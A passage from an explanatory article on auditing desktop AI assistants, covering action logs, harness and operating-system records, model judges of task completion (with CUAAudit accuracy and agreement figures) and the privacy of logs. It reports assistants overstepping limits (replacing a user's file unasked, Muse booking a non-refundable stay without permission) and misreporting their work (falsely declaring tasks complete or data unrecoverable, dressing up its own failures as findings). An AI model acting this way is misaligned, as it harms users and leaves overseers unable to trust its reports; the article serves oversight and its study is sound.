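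A search for the file name finds lines 4 and 5. Line 5 is the command that replaced the old file. Line 4 shows the model had received that file's name twelve seconds earlier, so it had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

The next step is to find out whether anyone asked for the replacement. The user's request in line 1 doesn't mention replacing a file. If Anna's email and the other messages contain no instructions about files either, prompt injection is unlikely. The remaining explanations are an honest mistake, in which the model didn't take the existing file into account, and overreach, in which it decided that replacing the file was fine. A reader can't tell from the log which of these two happened.

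The log can still help someone find a fix. The permission in line 5 let the assistant replace files, although the task only required creating one. The harness could allow new files in Documents but ask before replacing an existing one. If line 4 had been missing, the harness could instead make the assistant list a folder before saving there.

### Three incomplete records

| Record | What it adds | What it misses |
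|---|---|---|
| The model's stated reasons | How the model may have interpreted the request | Anything the model leaves out, misremembers or invents |
| The harness's log of tool calls | The commands, their arguments and the results the model received | What a program did after it started, and what a click meant if there is no screenshot |
| The operating system's log of effects | Files opened or changed, programs started and permissions used | The user's request, the reason for an action and changes on other companies' servers |

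If the assistant runs a script that deletes 300 files, the harness may record one command, while the operating system can record 300 deletions. If the assistant cancels a subscription on a website, the operating system may record only an encrypted connection. The harness records the click, but confirming that the subscription ended requires checking the website. Matching entries in the harness and operating system logs by time can connect the request to its effects. Running the assistant under its own account helps, because otherwise the operating system may attribute its changes to the user.

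The model's reasons are worth keeping in the log if they are marked as the model's own words. If the model wrote "no receipt, so unpaid" before adding a row to a list of unpaid bills, the user can see why the list includes a bill paid in cash. But the note can't prove that the assistant checked every receipt.

Assistants' reports on their own work can also be wrong. Replit's assistant wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore his data. Assistants in MyPCBench often declared unfinished tasks complete. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra presented failures caused by its own set-up as a key finding.

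### Asking another model to check

A second model can check the result, so the user doesn't have to rely on the assistant's report. In March 2026, *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) tested five models as judges. Each judge received a task's instruction and one screenshot of the final screen, then answered "done" or "not done" and gave the probability that the task was complete. The researchers compared these answers with the automatic checks in three sets of desktop tasks.

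| Judge | macOSWorld (Mac) | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 71% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87% | 68% | 73% |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85% | 69% | 72% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82% | 66% | 68% |

Even the best judge was wrong about a quarter of the Windows tasks. Accuracy also doesn't show what kind of mistake a judge makes. If an assistant failed 70 per cent of its tasks, a judge that always answered "not done" would be 70 per cent accurate but would miss every finished task.

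Sumyk and Kosovan measured calibration with the Brier score, this time without subtracting it from 1, so lower is better. The two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored much lower than the three open ones, which tended to be overconfident or poorly calibrated, especially on the Windows and Linux tasks. Some judges with similar accuracy had quite different calibration. That difference matters if a harness uses the judge's confidence to decide which results a person should check.

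The judges also disagreed with each other, most often on the Windows and Linux tasks. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of tasks on which two judges agree and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 80 per cent of tasks and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, κ is 0.6. Agreement was highest between the two commercial models and much lower between commercial and open models.

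Disagreement between two judge models can help a user decide which tasks to check. On OSWorld, GPT-4o's judgements were 77 per cent accurate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 79 per cent accurate. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 66 per cent of tasks and be right on 93 per cent of those, so the user could concentrate on the third on which they disagreed. If they made the same mistakes as often as possible, they would agree on 98 per cent of tasks but be right on only 79 per cent of those. High agreement is therefore reassuring only if the judges don't share weaknesses.

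All five models are old, and current ones would probably score higher. But even a better model couldn't tell from a final screenshot that the assistant had emailed a supplier along the way. The study measured only whether tasks were complete, and its judges had no record of earlier steps. A judge given the action log could also check for side effects, though it could still miss some.

### Private data and unread logs

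A log of everything the assistant saw duplicates the user's private information. It might contain a doctor's letter that the assistant opened while searching for bills, even after the user deletes the original. It also includes what other people wrote to the user.

The harness could store a fingerprint and a link to each message instead of its text. Anyone who still had the message could check that it was the one the model read. But if the message was gone, nobody could tell from the log whether it had contained an injected instruction. A compromise is to keep the full text on the user's computer for a month, then only the fingerprint.

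Storage space is less of a problem. If an assistant does 20 tasks a day with 50 actions each, and saves a 300-kilobyte screenshot after every action, it produces 1,000 screenshots a day. These take up about 300 megabytes a day, or 9 gigabytes a month.

Few people would read 1,000 log entries a day. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even when each one appeared in its own prompt, and they would probably miss more in a long list. A full log is mainly useful to someone who already suspects a problem, or to software that searches for one.

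Ordinary code could give everyone else a short daily list of lasting effects, such as "sent 2 emails, replaced 1 file". The code would build the list from the log, not the model's report, so the model couldn't exaggerate it. The user in the example could have learned on Monday that `invoices.csv` had been replaced, when an older copy was more likely to exist. The same kind of list could alert a company sooner to an incident like the false police tip, which Anthropic took two months to detect and report.

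### What users can inspect today

Mac users with a question like Aten's have little information to consult. If a program asked Tsai for Full Disk Access to read his mail but altered his backups instead, he wouldn't know. Apple's autumn changes to Full Disk Access mainly affect what access users grant, not what they can find out later.

Developers face a similar gap with Siri AI, Apple's assistant, which can act inside other companies' apps. In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a question-and-answer session on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked whether an app could show users what Siri AI had done for them and when. Apple's engineer didn't answer and suggested asking in another part of the forum.

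Muse already has a component, Sentinel, that could keep much of the necessary record. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel decides whether each action the model suggests can run, needs the user's approval or must not run. It could therefore record each suggested action, the permission that applied and its decision.

One Meta employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. A record of Sentinel's decision would show whether it had relied on an earlier approval or let the booking through by mistake. Customers have reason to want this evidence, because Meta's terms make them responsible for what Muse does. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, reports that Meta told Fortune that Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording and then confirm the choice in the settings.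 This is evidence that users consented to broad access, but it doesn't show what Muse read with that access.

Organisations can get more information about what an assistant did. Scalzi (2026), in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, explains that Microsoft's security software can monitor coding and desktop assistants on employees' computers as well as assistants in the cloud. Each managed assistant has its own identity, with named owners and a record of its sign-ins, which helps security staff distinguish its activity from an employee's. These features may require an extra licence and are designed for security teams, not for someone trying to find out what happened to a file on a home laptop.
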